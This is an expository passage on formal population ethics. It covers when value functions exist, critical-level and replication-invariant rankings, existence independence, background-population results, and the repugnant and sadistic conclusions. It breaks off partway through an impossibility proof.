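### When does a value function exist?

Blackorby and colleagues stated in 1996 that every social ordering in their framework has a value function, citing a theorem from Blackorby and Donaldson. The theorem was wrong, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson corrected it in *Population ethics and the existence of value functions* (2001). Continuity and the Pareto principle within each population size are enough to give an ordering of the pairs (n, v), but they don't guarantee that real numbers can represent that ordering.

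Representation can fail, as it does for the ranking that orders populations by average utility and breaks ties in favour of the larger one. This ranking is complete and transitive. For populations of the same size it is average utilitarianism, so there it satisfies strong Pareto, continuity and anonymity.

Suppose the ordering had a value function W. Two people at utility v are better than one, so W(2, v) is greater than W(1, v), and some fraction lies between them. If v′ is higher than v, one person at v′ is better than two at v, so the gap between W(1, v′) and W(2, v′) lies entirely above the gap for v. Each real number v would therefore need its own fraction. But no infinite list can contain all the real numbers, and one can contain all the fractions, so there are too few fractions and W cannot exist.

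The same ranking has no critical levels. Adding a person to (10, 10) above level 10 makes the history better because the average rises. Adding a person at exactly 10 also makes it better, because the average stays the same and the ranking breaks ties in favor of the larger population. Adding a person at any level below 10 lowers the average and makes the history worse, so no level leaves the new history exactly as good as the original.

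*Extended continuity* rules out this kind of jump. It requires that, for every u in Ω and every population size m, the sets {w ∈ Rᵐ : w R u} and {w ∈ Rᵐ : u R w} are closed. Ordinary continuity requires this only when m is the size of u. The tie-breaking rule violates extended continuity because (10, 10, 9.9), (10, 10, 9.99) and so on are all worse than (10, 10), but the vector they approach, (10, 10, 10), is better.

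*A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) proves that an ordering satisfies extended continuity if and only if it has a value function that is continuous within each population size. *Representing an ordering when the population varies* (Broome, 2003) proves another representation theorem for distributions of well-being with different populations.

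A ranking can have a value function without satisfying extended continuity if we allow the function to jump. For example, let the value of a one-person history be that person's utility, and let the value of a larger population be its average utility, plus 1 if the average is positive. Two people with any positive average are better than one person with utility 0.5, but two people with an average of 0 are worse, so extended continuity fails.

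The existence of critical levels also guarantees a value function, together with strong Pareto and continuity within each size. Blackorby and colleagues write that some rankings satisfying all their basic axioms have no value function, but those axioms include the existence of critical levels, and a short argument rules such rankings out:

1. Suppose u is better than w. Pad one or both until they have the same size, N. The padded version of u then has the higher representative utility.
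2. Choose a fraction r between the two representative utilities. By transitivity, N people at r are worse than u and better than w.
3. List all the uniform populations in which the common utility is a fraction. This is possible because population sizes and fractions can both be listed. Give the first population on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on.
4. Let the value of any vector be the sum of the weights of the listed populations that it is better than. By transitivity, u is better than every listed population that w is better than. It is also better than N people at r, which w is not, so u has the higher value. Equally good vectors get the same value.

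The converse is false. The ranking that always places larger populations above smaller ones has no critical levels, but it satisfies extended continuity and has a value function. One such function gives every one-person history a value between 1 and 2, every two-person history a value between 2 and 3, and so on.

If we accept extended continuity, we can derive critical levels from a weaker assumption. Suppose that, for any history, adding someone with a good enough life would make it no worse, and adding someone with a bad enough life would make it no better. Extended continuity implies that the utilities at which adding the person makes the history no worse form a closed set, and so do those at which it makes the history no better. Neither set is empty, by assumption, and completeness implies that every utility belongs to at least one of them. Two non-empty closed sets that together cover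 a line must overlap, so some utility belongs to both, and that is the critical level.

Completeness and transitivity are also necessary for a value function to represent a ranking, because the ordering of the real numbers has both properties. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked needs another form of representation, such as several value functions, where the ranking orders a pair only if all the functions agree.

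### Copying populations instead of padding them

The main alternative to padding is *replication invariance*, under which a population is exactly as good as any number of copies of it taken together. For example, (10, 10) is as good as (10, 10, 10, 10). The economist Hugh Dalton introduced the idea in 1920 for measuring income inequality. It is plausible there because two identical copies of a country are together just as unequal as one.

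To compare (10, 10) with (7, 7, 7), we can make three copies of the first population and two of the second. This gives six people at 10 and six people at 7, and the first group is better by strong Pareto. By transitivity, (10, 10) is better than (7, 7, 7). We don't need a critical level or, in this example, a way to trade one person's gain against another's loss.

The drawback of replication invariance is that population size no longer matters, because n people at utility v are exactly as good as one person at v. Any population is therefore exactly as good as a single person at its representative utility, and the value function is v. If we rank populations of equal size by total utility, we get average utilitarianism. If we rank them by generalized utilitarianism instead, we rank populations of all sizes by the average of their transformed utilities.

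This makes replication invariance hard to accept as a principle about how many people should exist. It implies that a billion people at −10 are no worse than one person at −10. Trannoy and Weymark give a less extreme example, in which a poor country's average utility falls very slightly while its population grows substantially. This is a loss on any per-person measure if relative inequality stays the same. With a fixed critical level, the change can be an improvement if enough of the added people are above that level.

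Average utilitarianism satisfies replication invariance and also has critical levels, so the two approaches are compatible. They conflict when the critical level is constant. If that level is 3, the population (10, 10) has a value of 14 and two copies of it have a value of 28, so copying it is an improvement. Copying a population with a negative value makes things worse.

Replication invariance has nevertheless been standard in inequality research since the 1970s, because economists often want to compare countries or years without counting size as an advantage. In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) adopt it to compare societies by how far people's income prospects depend on circumstances such as their parents' income. They divide each society into groups by circumstance, calculate the expected utility of each group's income distribution, and give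 extra weight to groups with poor prospects.

They first derive this measure for groups of equal size, then extend it to societies with different populations and unequal groups. One axiom for this extension is that a society's welfare stays the same if every group becomes k times as large and keeps its income distribution. In the resulting formula, each group counts according to its share of the population, and the total number of people doesn't appear. Wienand and colleagues apply the measure to Americans born in different decades and to different regions of the United States. A per-person measure makes sense for these comparisons because a region shouldn't score higher merely for having more residents. This application doesn't support the view that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad.

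### The empty population

Ω contains only populations of at least one person, so it leaves out the history in which nobody ever lives. Blackorby and colleagues note that we can include this empty history by giving it its own critical level, the utility at which a history with only one person is exactly as good as the empty one. We can then compare the empty history with any other population by padding.

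If the critical level for the empty population is 3, as it is for every other population, the empty history has a value of 0. It is then worse than (10, 10), which has a value of 14, but better than (2, 2), which has a value of −2, although both lives in (2, 2) are worth living. Under average utilitarianism we have to choose the empty population's critical level separately, because the average utility of no people is undefined. Replication invariance doesn't determine it either, because copies of an empty population are still empty.

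## What follows if unaffected people may be ignored?

Padding lets us compare populations of different sizes, but the critical level may still depend on how many people already exist and how well their lives go. Most choices affect only a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives, so it would be convenient to ignore the others. Anyone who accepts the basic axioms and thinks we may always ignore unaffected people must use the same critical level for every population and rank histories by adding up a separate contribution from each life.

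### The family and Euclid

Parfit imagined a parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child. Blackorby and colleagues add the long-dead mathematician Euclid to the example. In outcome x, the parent spends the family's spare resources on the first child. In outcome y, the parent has a second child and spends those resources on that child.

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Euclid |
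|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 5 | never exists | same in both |
| y | 6 | 0 | 6 | same in both |

The family's total utility is 11 in x and 12 in y. Euclid adds the same amount to each, so total utilitarianism always ranks y higher, which many people find hard to accept. Under critical-level utilitarianism with level c, the family contributes 11 − 2c in x and 12 − 3c in y, so x, the one-child history, is better exactly when c is greater than 1. Euclid again makes no difference, because he adds his utility minus c to both totals.

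Under average utilitarianism, Euclid matters:

| Euclid's utility | Average in x | Average in y | Better history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | x |
| 0 | 3.67 | 3 | x |
| −10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | y |
| Euclid never exists | 5.5 | 4 | x |

The verdict changes when Euclid's utility falls below −8, so a parent who wants to maximise average utility needs to know roughly how good Euclid's life was. Blackorby and colleagues misprint the averages for the family alone as 3.7 and 3, which are the averages when Euclid is included with a utility of 0.

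### Three independence axioms

People are *unconcerned* if they live in both histories and are equally well off in both. Blackorby and colleagues state three axioms, each letting us ignore more about these people than the one before. In the formulas, w and s list the utilities of the unconcerned, and (u, w) is the vector formed by joining u and w.

*Same-number independence* requires that, for all n and m, all u and v in Rⁿ, and all w and s in Rᵐ, (u, w) R (v, w) if and only if (u, s) R (v, s).

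Total and average utilitarianism both satisfy this axiom, but some rankings that favour equality do not. One of them uses the weights behind the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For three people, it multiplies the highest utility by 1, the middle one by 3 and the lowest by 5, then adds the results. If two people can have either (10, 4) or (6, 6), the better option depends on a third person whom the choice does not affect:

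| Third person's utility | Value with (10, 4) | Value with (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 100 | 150 | 148 |

The worse-off of the other two people gets three times the weight of the better-off one when the third person is at the bottom, but only 5/3 times the weight when the third person is at the top. In the second case, a gain of 2 for the worse-off person no longer makes up for a loss of 4 to the better-off one.

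*Utility independence* extends the condition to populations of different sizes: for all u and v in Ω, and all w and s of the same length, (u, w) R (v, w) if and only if (u, s) R (v, s). Either u or v may be empty. Average utilitarianism violates this axiom because its ranking of x and y depends on Euclid's utility.

*Existence independence*: for all u, v and w in Ω, (u, w) R (v, w) if and only if u R v.

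This axiom lets us rank alternatives by the utilities of the affected people alone. It implies utility independence, because (u, w) R (v, w) and (u, s) R (v, s) are both equivalent to u R v. Utility independence in turn implies same-number independence, which is the special case where u and v have the same length.

### From independence to addition

The central theorem concerns rankings that satisfy strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity and the existence of critical levels. Blackorby and colleagues prove that such a ranking satisfies existence independence if and only if it is *critical-level generalized utilitarianism*. This means that there is a number α and a continuous, increasing function g, with g(0) = 0, such that u R v exactly when

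[g(u₁) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)] ≥ [g(v₁) − g(α)] + … + [g(vₘ) − g(α)].

The proof is easy in one direction, because adding the same people to both histories adds the same amount to both sums, so the order stays the same. The other direction has three steps.

We first show that the ranking is additive within each population size. Take Ann, Bea and Cal, and suppose that Bea's rising from 1 to 4 exactly makes up for Ann's falling from 25 to 16. Bea's rising from 4 to 9 makes up for the same fall. Suppose also that Bea's rising from 1 to 4 makes up for Cal's falling from 49 to 36. With utilities in the order Ann, Bea, Cal:

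1. (16, 9, 36) I (25, 4, 36), by the trade between Ann and Bea, since Cal is unaffected.
2. (25, 4, 36) I (25, 1, 49), by the trade between Bea and Cal, since Ann is unaffected.
3. (25, 1, 49) I (16, 4, 49), by the trade between Ann and Bea again.
4. By transitivity, (16, 9, 36) I (16, 4, 49).

Bea's rise from 4 to 9 therefore makes up for Cal's fall too. Her rises from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 are worth the same whether we measure them against Ann's losses or Cal's, so we can mark off steps of equal value along her scale at 1, 4 and 9, as if g were the square root. We can fill in the rest of g with smaller and smaller steps. The full proof uses a theorem by Gérard Debreu, which represents the ranking by a continuous function, and one by W. M. Gorman, which shows that this function must be a sum, up to a rescaling. Debreu's theorem requires the ranking to be complete and transitive.

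The argument needs at least three people. With only two, same-number independence adds nothing to strong Pareto, because if one person is unaffected, strong Pareto already makes the ranking follow the other's utility. Anonymity makes g the same for everyone. Existence independence makes it the same for every population size, since adding the same people to two vectors can't change their order.

The second step shows that every population has the same critical level. Suppose it is 3 for (10, 10), so that (10, 10, 3) I (10, 10). By existence independence, we can add three people at 7 to both sides, which gives (7, 7, 7, 10, 10, 3) I (7, 7, 7, 10, 10). We can then remove the two people at 10, leaving (7, 7, 7, 3) I (7, 7, 7). The same argument works for any other population, so we only need to assume that one population has a critical level. This step uses neither completeness nor transitivity,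 so it also applies to rankings that leave some pairs unranked.

Finally, we pad the smaller population with people at α and compare the sums of transformed utilities. Moving the added terms to the other side gives the formula above. If both populations have fewer than three people, we first pad both to three.

The theorem leaves both g and α open. To get critical-level utilitarianism, where g makes no difference, we can add what Blackorby and colleagues call *incremental equity*, the condition that a given rise in one person's utility is equally good whoever gets it.

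In the family example, the choice of α matters more than the choice of g. If the critical level is 0, x is as good as (6, 5, 0), and y has the utilities (6, 6, 0) in a different order. Strong Pareto then ranks y above x, however much priority g gives to the worse off. If the critical level is positive, that priority can have a large effect. When g is the square root, the one-child history is better at any critical level above about 0.05, whereas with a linear g the level must be above 1.

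### If the number of people still matters

Utility independence alone gives a slightly larger class of rankings. By this axiom, the effect of adding a person at c cannot depend on how well off the existing people are, so all populations of the same size share a critical level. Populations of different sizes need not. If cₙ is the critical level for a population of n people, the value of a vector u is

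[g(u₁) − g(c₀)] + [g(u₂) − g(c₁)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(cₙ₋₁)].

When we leave out the empty population, c₀ can be any number. Blackorby and colleagues report that these are the only rankings that satisfy the basic axioms and utility independence.

The Euclid example shows what still goes wrong. Let g leave utilities unchanged, and let the critical level be 0 for populations of up to three people and 9 for larger ones. If Euclid's utility is ξ, x has a value of 11 + ξ and y has a value of 12 + ξ, so y is better whatever ξ is. Suppose historians then discover that Euclid had a twin brother with the same utility. The values become 11 + 2ξ for x and 3 + 2ξ for y, so x is now better. The ranking changes because the second child is now the fifth person rather than the fourth, which raises the critical level for adding that child from 0 to 9. The parent can choose without knowing how well Euclid lived,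 but still needs to know whether he had a twin.

Someone might accept this because they think an additional life matters more when few people have ever lived. But they would have to decide which populations count as small. Blackorby and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so without considering how many people the solar system or the universe can support, which is a fact about what is possible rather than what is good.

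### Other routes to the same rankings

Blackorby and Donaldson used a different condition, the *population substitution principle*, when they introduced critical-level generalized utilitarianism in 1984. Under this principle, giving every member of a group the group's representative utility makes the history neither better nor worse. If g is the square root, for example, (16, 4, w) must be as good as (9, 9, w) for every w.

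The Gini ranking fails this test. Its two-person weights give (10, 4) a representative utility of 5.5, so (10, 4) and (5.5, 5.5) are equally good. But when a third person at 100 is added to each, the first has a value of 150 and the second only 144. The principle, combined with strong Pareto, continuity and anonymity, implies generalized utilitarianism with the same g at every population size. Average utilitarianism also satisfies the principle, so a constant critical level requires another assumption.

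A decade later, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, characterised the same family using an axiom that looks much weaker. *Independence of the utilities of the dead* applies only to people whose lives are already over, and only if their birth dates, lengths of life and lifetime utilities are the same in both histories. It applies to Euclid, for example, but not to a living neighbour or someone born next century, even if they are unaffected.

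The weaker axiom still has the same effect, because strong Pareto makes birth dates and lengths of life irrelevant when everyone's lifetime utility stays the same. For a fixed population, Blackorby and colleagues replace each history with an equally good one in which all the unaffected people live for a single early period and everyone else is born afterwards. The unaffected are dead by then, so the axiom applies to them. The argument assumes that people could have had the same lifetime utility in a much shorter life, at a different date. If that is right, anyone who ignores the dead must also ignore unaffected people who are alive.

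Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, obtain a similar result without starting from utilities. They describe each life by its *position*, which may include income, health or a whole life course, and each population by its *profile*, the number of people in each position. Their theorem has three axioms:

- The ranking of profiles is complete and transitive.
- *Union*: profile I is at least as good as J if and only if I + K is at least as good as J + K, where + combines two groups of people.
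- *Archimedeanity*: if K is better than L, then for any I and J, adding enough copies of K to I gives a better profile than adding the same number of copies of L to J.

A ranking satisfies all three exactly when we can assign a number to each position so that it orders profiles by the sum of their members' numbers. Union is existence independence in another notation. Anonymity is part of the framework, because a profile records only how many people are in each position. The theorem does not assume strong Pareto, continuity or the existence of critical levels.

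Its proof uses the differences between profiles. By Union, I is better than J if and only if the difference I − J, which may contain negative numbers of people, is better than no change. The differences that are better than no change form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and so do the differences that are worse. A flat surface separates the two sets, and its slope in each direction gives the number for that position.

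We can multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant, but we can't move their zero. A position has a positive number if adding a person there is an improvement. Rusonik and Gilboa interpret zero as the point where the planner considers a person indifferent between existing and not existing. The theorem doesn't require that interpretation, because it shows only that adding a person at zero leaves the population exactly as good as before. This makes zero the critical level, and a life at that level may still be well worth living.

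Archimedeanity has the same role here as continuity in the earlier theorem. It excludes leximin, for example, under which no number of people rising from 100 to 101 can compensate for one person falling from 10 to 1. Rusonik and Gilboa regard this axiom as crucial in judging where utilitarian reasoning applies. The axiom implies that if being alive is better than being dead, and a monthly income of $1,100 is better than one of $1,000, then raising enough people's incomes from $1,000 to $1,100 must outweigh a death. Someone who rejects that conclusion can keep Union and give up representing the ordering by a sum of real numbers.

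They defend completeness on the practical ground that society will make decisions that affect future populations whether or not a theory ranks the results. That is a good reason to want a procedure for choosing, but it doesn't show that one of any two histories must be at least as good as the other.

### Should unaffected people count?

Blackorby and colleagues defend existence independence with a story about a small group who leave Earth and, after generations in space, settle on a planet of a distant star. The colonists and the people on Earth lose contact, and neither group can affect the other. It seems that the colonists should be able to make an important decision without knowing how many people live on Earth or how well their lives go.

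For example, suppose the colonists must choose between (10, 10) and (7, 7, 7), and that there are a thousand people on Earth, all with the same utility. If that utility is 5, the average over everyone is 5.010 with the smaller colony and 5.006 with the larger one, so average utilitarianism favours the smaller colony. If that utility is −5, the averages are −4.970 and −4.964, so average utilitarianism favours the larger colony. It is hard to see why misery on a planet the colonists will never hear from should be a reason for them to have more children.

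The same authors also point out that we know very little about the number and well-being of the long dead, or of future people whom our choices won't affect. They suspect that this ignorance will force decision makers to act as if they accepted existence independence anyway. This argument is weaker than the story about the colony, because a fact can be relevant even when nobody can find it out. It gives more support to using the axiom in practice than to believing it.

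The main reason to reject the axiom is concern for equality. Whether a new person makes a population more or less equal depends on how everyone else is doing, so an egalitarian can't ignore the unaffected. The objection is that inequality is bad in itself. If Bea is miserable because Ann is richer, Bea's utility already includes that misery, and a change in Ann's income that makes Bea feel worse affects her.

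Rusonik and Gilboa note that we could instead include such comparisons in the description of a position, for example having half of what others have. Union then requires us to rank impossible profiles, including one in which two people each have half as much as the other.

A utility vector contains no information about who lives near whom, so within the framework an egalitarian can't ignore people on distant planets but not neighbours. If we may ignore the 5 in (10, 10, 5) when it belongs to someone on Earth, we may also ignore it when it belongs to the colonist next door. To keep the distinction, the egalitarian must deny that histories can be reduced to lists of utilities. Otherwise, they must either count inequality everywhere, including inequality with the ancient dead, or not count it as a separate consideration at all.

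If we accept existence independence and also want to avoid the repugnant conclusion, the critical level must be positive. Some populations of miserable people then rank above larger populations whose lives are all worth living, which is known as the *sadistic conclusion*. Blackorby and colleagues think independence is worth keeping despite this.

### When most people are unaffected

Rejecting independence may make less practical difference than it seems. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when a large *background population* exists whichever option we choose, many rankings that violate independence agree with rankings that satisfy it.

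For average utilitarianism, we can see why with a little algebra. Let c be the average utility of the background population, and let V(X) be the value of the affected population X under critical-level utilitarianism with level c. The average utility of X and Z together is

c + V(X) / (|X| + |Z|),

where |X| and |Z| are the sizes of the two populations. When we compare X with another affected population Y, c is the same on both sides, and the denominators differ only by the difference between |X| and |Y|. If Z is large enough, the option with the higher V therefore has the higher average. Average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism whenever the latter strictly prefers one option, and the critical level is the average utility of the unaffected people.

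The background population does not always have to be large. If X is better than Y at the critical level c, Tarsney and Thomas show that average utilitarianism agrees whenever

|Z| > (|X|V(Y) − |Y|V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

In the colony example with Earth at −5, (7, 7, 7) has a value of 36 and (10, 10) has a value of 30. The formula gives (3 × 30 − 2 × 36) / 6 = 3, so four people on Earth are enough. With Earth at 0.9, the two values are almost equal, and we need more than 180 people.

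Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for rankings that take inequality into account. One of these ranks populations by total utility minus a penalty for inequality, which is a constant times the number of people times the average gap in utility between two people. As the background population grows, this ranking approaches one that adds up transformed utilities. The transformation depends on how utility is distributed in the background population.

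For instance, suppose the constant is 1/4, and half the background population is at 0 and half at 10. Their formula then weights each unit of utility by 1.5 below 0, by 1 between 0 and 10, and by 0.5 above 10, and the critical level is 1.25. The concern for equality becomes priority for the worse off, as in critical-level generalized utilitarianism.

Some rankings, such as *geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism*, behave quite differently. This ranking lists people from worst off to best off and multiplies the kth utility by βᵏ, where β is between 0 and 1. With a large background population, it approaches a version of leximin with a critical level equal to the highest utility in the background. If β is 0.9 and a history contains two people at 99 and at least 66 at 100, adding someone at 99.9 makes the history worse, because it pushes everyone at 100 down the list to positions with less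 weight. Tarsney and Thomas call a more extreme result of this kind the "Snobbish Conclusion" and think it "seems crazy".

To judge whether real background populations are large enough, we can start with the past. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, more than ten times the number alive today. If we also count other mammals, and assume that at least 10¹¹ have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs, with a tenth of them dying each year, the total is at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Giving animals less weight according to their brains and lifespans reduces this to about 10¹³, still about a thousand times the present human population. These numbers are large compared with the populations that most decisions affect, but perhaps not compared with everyone who might live in the future.

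A defender of average utilitarianism could reply that we should count only lives that we can still affect or that lie in our future. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who both follow this rule can work against each other. Suppose A can create either one early life at welfare 0 or one later life at −1, and B will then create either three lives at 5 or one at 6.

If A creates the early life, at 0, it is over when B chooses, so B ignores it and creates the single life at 6, for an average of 3 over both lives. If A creates the later life, at −1, B has to count it and creates three lives at 5, for an average of 3.5. A therefore prefers to create the later life. But both A and B would prefer the early life together with three lives at 5 to this result, because the average would be 3.75 for A and 5 for B, who ignores the early life.

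Even when the rankings agree, average utilitarians need to know about unaffected people, because the average utility of those people sets the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas think that if most of the unaffected population is small animals with short lives, the average is probably close to zero and may be negative. Average utilitarianism would then rank most options almost as total utilitarianism does, and would favour enough lives barely worth living over a few excellent ones.

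## Which rankings does the framework allow, and what does each give up?

Existence independence allows only one family of rankings, each with a fixed critical level. Without that axiom, the critical level can vary with the size or well-being of the population, which allows many more rankings. Blackorby and colleagues tested the main ones against a common set of axioms in 2001. They concentrated on versions that rank populations of equal size by total utility, so the rankings differ only in how they trade off population size against average utility.

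In the table below, n is the number of people, μ is their average utility and α is a fixed positive level.

| Ranking | Value | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | nμ | 0 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | n(μ − α) | α |
| Number-sensitive critical-level utilitarianism | n(μ − c̄ₙ), where c̄ₙ is the average of c₀, …, cₙ₋₁ | cₙ |
| Average utilitarianism | μ | μ |
| Number-dampened utilitarianism | f(n)μ, where f is a positive function | a multiple of μ that depends on n |
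| Restricted critical-level utilitarianism | n(μ − α) if μ > α; μ/α − 1 if 0 < μ ≤ α; nμ − 1 if μ ≤ 0 | α, μ and 0 in the three cases |

All six satisfy strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity and the existence of critical levels.

### Where the critical level can lie

If a critical level is negative, adding someone whose life is not worth living can make a history better. Blackorby and colleagues find this unacceptable and add the axiom of *non-negative critical levels*, which average utilitarianism violates. The average of (6, −14) is −4, so adding a person at −2 raises the average and counts as an improvement. Parfit imagined a world in which sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing, and would make any new children suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children.

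Some critical levels must also be positive if we want to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues prove this for rankings that never prefer an unequal distribution to an equal one with the same total. Suppose that every added life above zero makes a history better, and start with (10, 10):

1. Add forty people at 0.5. By assumption, this is an improvement.
2. The total is now 40, and there are 42 people. Give everyone the average, about 0.95. This makes things no worse.
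3. Raise everyone to 1, which is an improvement.

By transitivity, 42 people at 1 are better than two people at 10. The same steps work for any starting population and any target welfare level above zero, as long as we add enough people. So if a ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion, it must imply that adding some lives worth living makes a history worse.

Critical-level utilitarianism uses the same positive critical level for every population size. The number-sensitive version can use a level of 0 for small populations. If the levels are never negative and never fall as the population grows, one positive level is enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because the levels for all larger populations are then positive too.

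### Making additional people count for less

Hurka proposed in 1983 that the value of an extra life should depend on how many people there are. The ranking would resemble total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for very large ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned this into a formula, multiplying average utility by a function f(n) that rises more and more slowly. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gives Ng's function as

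f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, with k between 0 and 1.

If k is 0.9, f(1) = 1, f(2) = 1.9 and f(3) = 2.71, and f(n) never reaches 10 however large n becomes. One person at 100 has a value of 100, so no number of people at 10 can match it.

To find the critical level, we look for the utility c at which adding a person leaves f(n)μ unchanged. This gives

c = μ[(n + 1)f(n)/f(n + 1) − n].

When k is 0.9 and average utility is 100, the critical level is about 5 for a population of one, 44 for a population of ten and 97 for a population of fifty. As the population grows, the ranking moves from close to total utilitarianism, whose critical level is 0, to close to average utilitarianism, whose critical level here is 100.

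*Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) reports that if f never decreases, these rankings avoid the repugnant conclusion exactly when f has an upper bound. If the critical level is always half the average, for example, f grows roughly like the square root of n. Its growth slows, but it has no upper bound, so enough people at any positive utility still outrank any smaller population.

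The critical level is a multiple of the average, so it is undesirably negative whenever the average is negative and the multiple is positive. Total utilitarianism, where the multiple is always zero, is the only member of the family without negative critical levels.

### Changing the rule for bad populations

The repair Hurka suggested in 2000 uses f(n)μ when the average is positive, and total utility when it is zero or negative. Adding a miserable person to a miserable population then always makes things worse. The simplest example, *restricted average utilitarianism*, ranks histories with a positive average by that average, and the rest by their totals.

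Blackorby and colleagues apply the same idea to critical-level utilitarianism. Their restricted version divides populations into three groups. Populations with an average above α rank highest and are compared by critical-level utilitarianism. Those with a positive average no higher than α rank next and are compared by that average. The rest rank lowest and are compared by their totals. The formulas in the table subtract 1 in the lower two groups to keep the three groups in order.

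The cost is that unaffected people matter again. In the family example, where the parent has one child in x and two in y, let α be 2:

| Euclid's utility | Average in x | Average in y | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 15 | 14 |
| −14 | −1 | −0.5 | −4 | −3 |

The one-child history is better if Euclid had a good life and worse if he had a terrible one. (Blackorby and colleagues print 18 instead of 14, which contradicts the verdict they give.)

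### Weighting people by rank

*Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) limits the value of population size in a different way. Its *rank-discounted* ranking is the geometric ranking that gave odd results with a large background population, except that it subtracts a reference level c from each utility before multiplying by βʳ, where r is the person's rank from the bottom. The ranking can first apply an increasing transformation to the utilities, but the examples here omit this step.

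If β is 0.9 and c is 0, any number of people at 1 have a total value below 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. One person at 10 has a value of 9, so no number of lives at 1 is better. When everyone in a population is equally well off, this formula is Ng's multiplied by a constant. The two rankings differ only when there is inequality, because Asheim and Zuber give the worse off more weight.

The reference level c is the critical level only when nobody's utility is above it. Otherwise the critical level lies between c and the highest utility in the population. With the same β and c, the critical level is 1 for one person at utility 10, about 6.5 for ten people at 10, and about 9.95 for fifty. Adding someone at 9 to the fifty therefore makes the history worse.

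Asheim and Zuber keep two restricted forms of existence independence. When comparing populations of the same size, we may ignore an unaffected person who is better off than everyone else in both. When comparing any two populations, we may ignore an unaffected person who is worse off than everyone else in both. Their ranking approaches critical-level generalized utilitarianism as β approaches 1, and a form of leximin as β approaches 0.

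### Two versions of the sadistic conclusion

A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion but gives negative value to lives between zero and that level. Suppose α is 30. One person at −30 has a value of −30 − 30 = −60, and four people at 10 have a value of 4 × (10 − 30) = −80. A history with one wretched life is therefore better than a history with four lives worth living.

Blackorby and colleagues say that a ranking implies the *sadistic conclusion* if, for every population size n and every negative utility ξ, it ranks n people at ξ as better than some larger number m of people at some positive utility ε. Every critical-level ranking with a positive α implies it, because a population with enough lives just above zero has a lower value than n people at ξ.

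The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who coined the term, defined it differently. In his definition, a ranking implies the sadistic conclusion if, in at least one case, it is better to add people with negative welfare to an existing population than to add people with positive welfare, when the existing people are unaffected. Arrhenius calls a claim about whole populations, much like the one above, the *strong* sadistic conclusion, and Asheim and Zuber call it the *very* sadistic conclusion.

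Average utilitarianism avoids the version about whole populations, because a population whose lives are all worth living always has a higher average than one whose lives are all not worth living. But it does not avoid the version about additions. If the population is one person at 100, adding someone at −1 lowers the average to 49.5, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it to about 2. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the one bad life above adding the hundred good ones.

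Ng's ranking has the same problem, as Arrhenius shows with k = 0.9. If we start again with one person at 100, adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, while adding two people at 1 gives about 92.

Arrhenius allows the existing population to be empty, so any ranking that implies the version about whole populations also implies the one about additions. The converse fails, and the choice of definition decides which rankings pass:

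| Ranking | Utility independence | Existence independence | Non-negative critical levels | Avoids the repugnant conclusion | Avoids the sadistic conclusion: whole populations | Avoids the sadistic conclusion: additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Critical-level, α positive | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Number-sensitive, levels rising from zero | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
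| Average | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Number-dampened, f bounded and never falling | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Restricted average | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Restricted critical-level | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rank-discounted | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

All of them except the rank-discounted ranking also satisfy same-number independence. That ranking violates it because the relative weight it gives two people depends on how many others rank between them.

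Passing the test for whole populations can mean little, because a ranking fails it only if *every* population of bad lives is better than some larger population of good ones. The rank-discounted ranking with β at 0.9 and a reference level of 1 passes, but it gives one person at −0.1 a value of −0.99 and ten people at 0.1 a value of about −5.3, so it ranks the one bad life above the ten good ones.

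Blackorby and colleagues mention a stronger axiom, under which every population of lives worth living must be better than every population of lives not worth living. The restricted rankings and average utilitarianism both satisfy it. The 2003 journal version lists an axiom called "priority for lives worth living" where the earlier abstract had the sadistic conclusion.

### Why utility independence forces a choice

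No row of the table has "yes" in every column, and a theorem stated by Blackorby and colleagues explains why. No ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity, existence of critical levels, utility independence and non-negative critical levels can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion about whole populations.

Utility independence leaves only the number-sensitive family, in which we add up the utilities, possibly after a transformation, and subtract a total that depends only on the number of people. Suppose such a ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion because ten people at 100 are at least as good as any larger number at 1. Let V be the value of the ten people. Then:

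1. However large m is, m people at 1 have a value of at most V.
2. Lower each of the m people from 1 to 0.5. If there is no transformation, their value falls by m/2, and the amount we subtract for numbers stays the same. So m people at 0.5 have a value of at most V − m/2.
3. As m grows, V − m/2 falls without limit. It eventually drops below the value of any given population, including a million people at −100.

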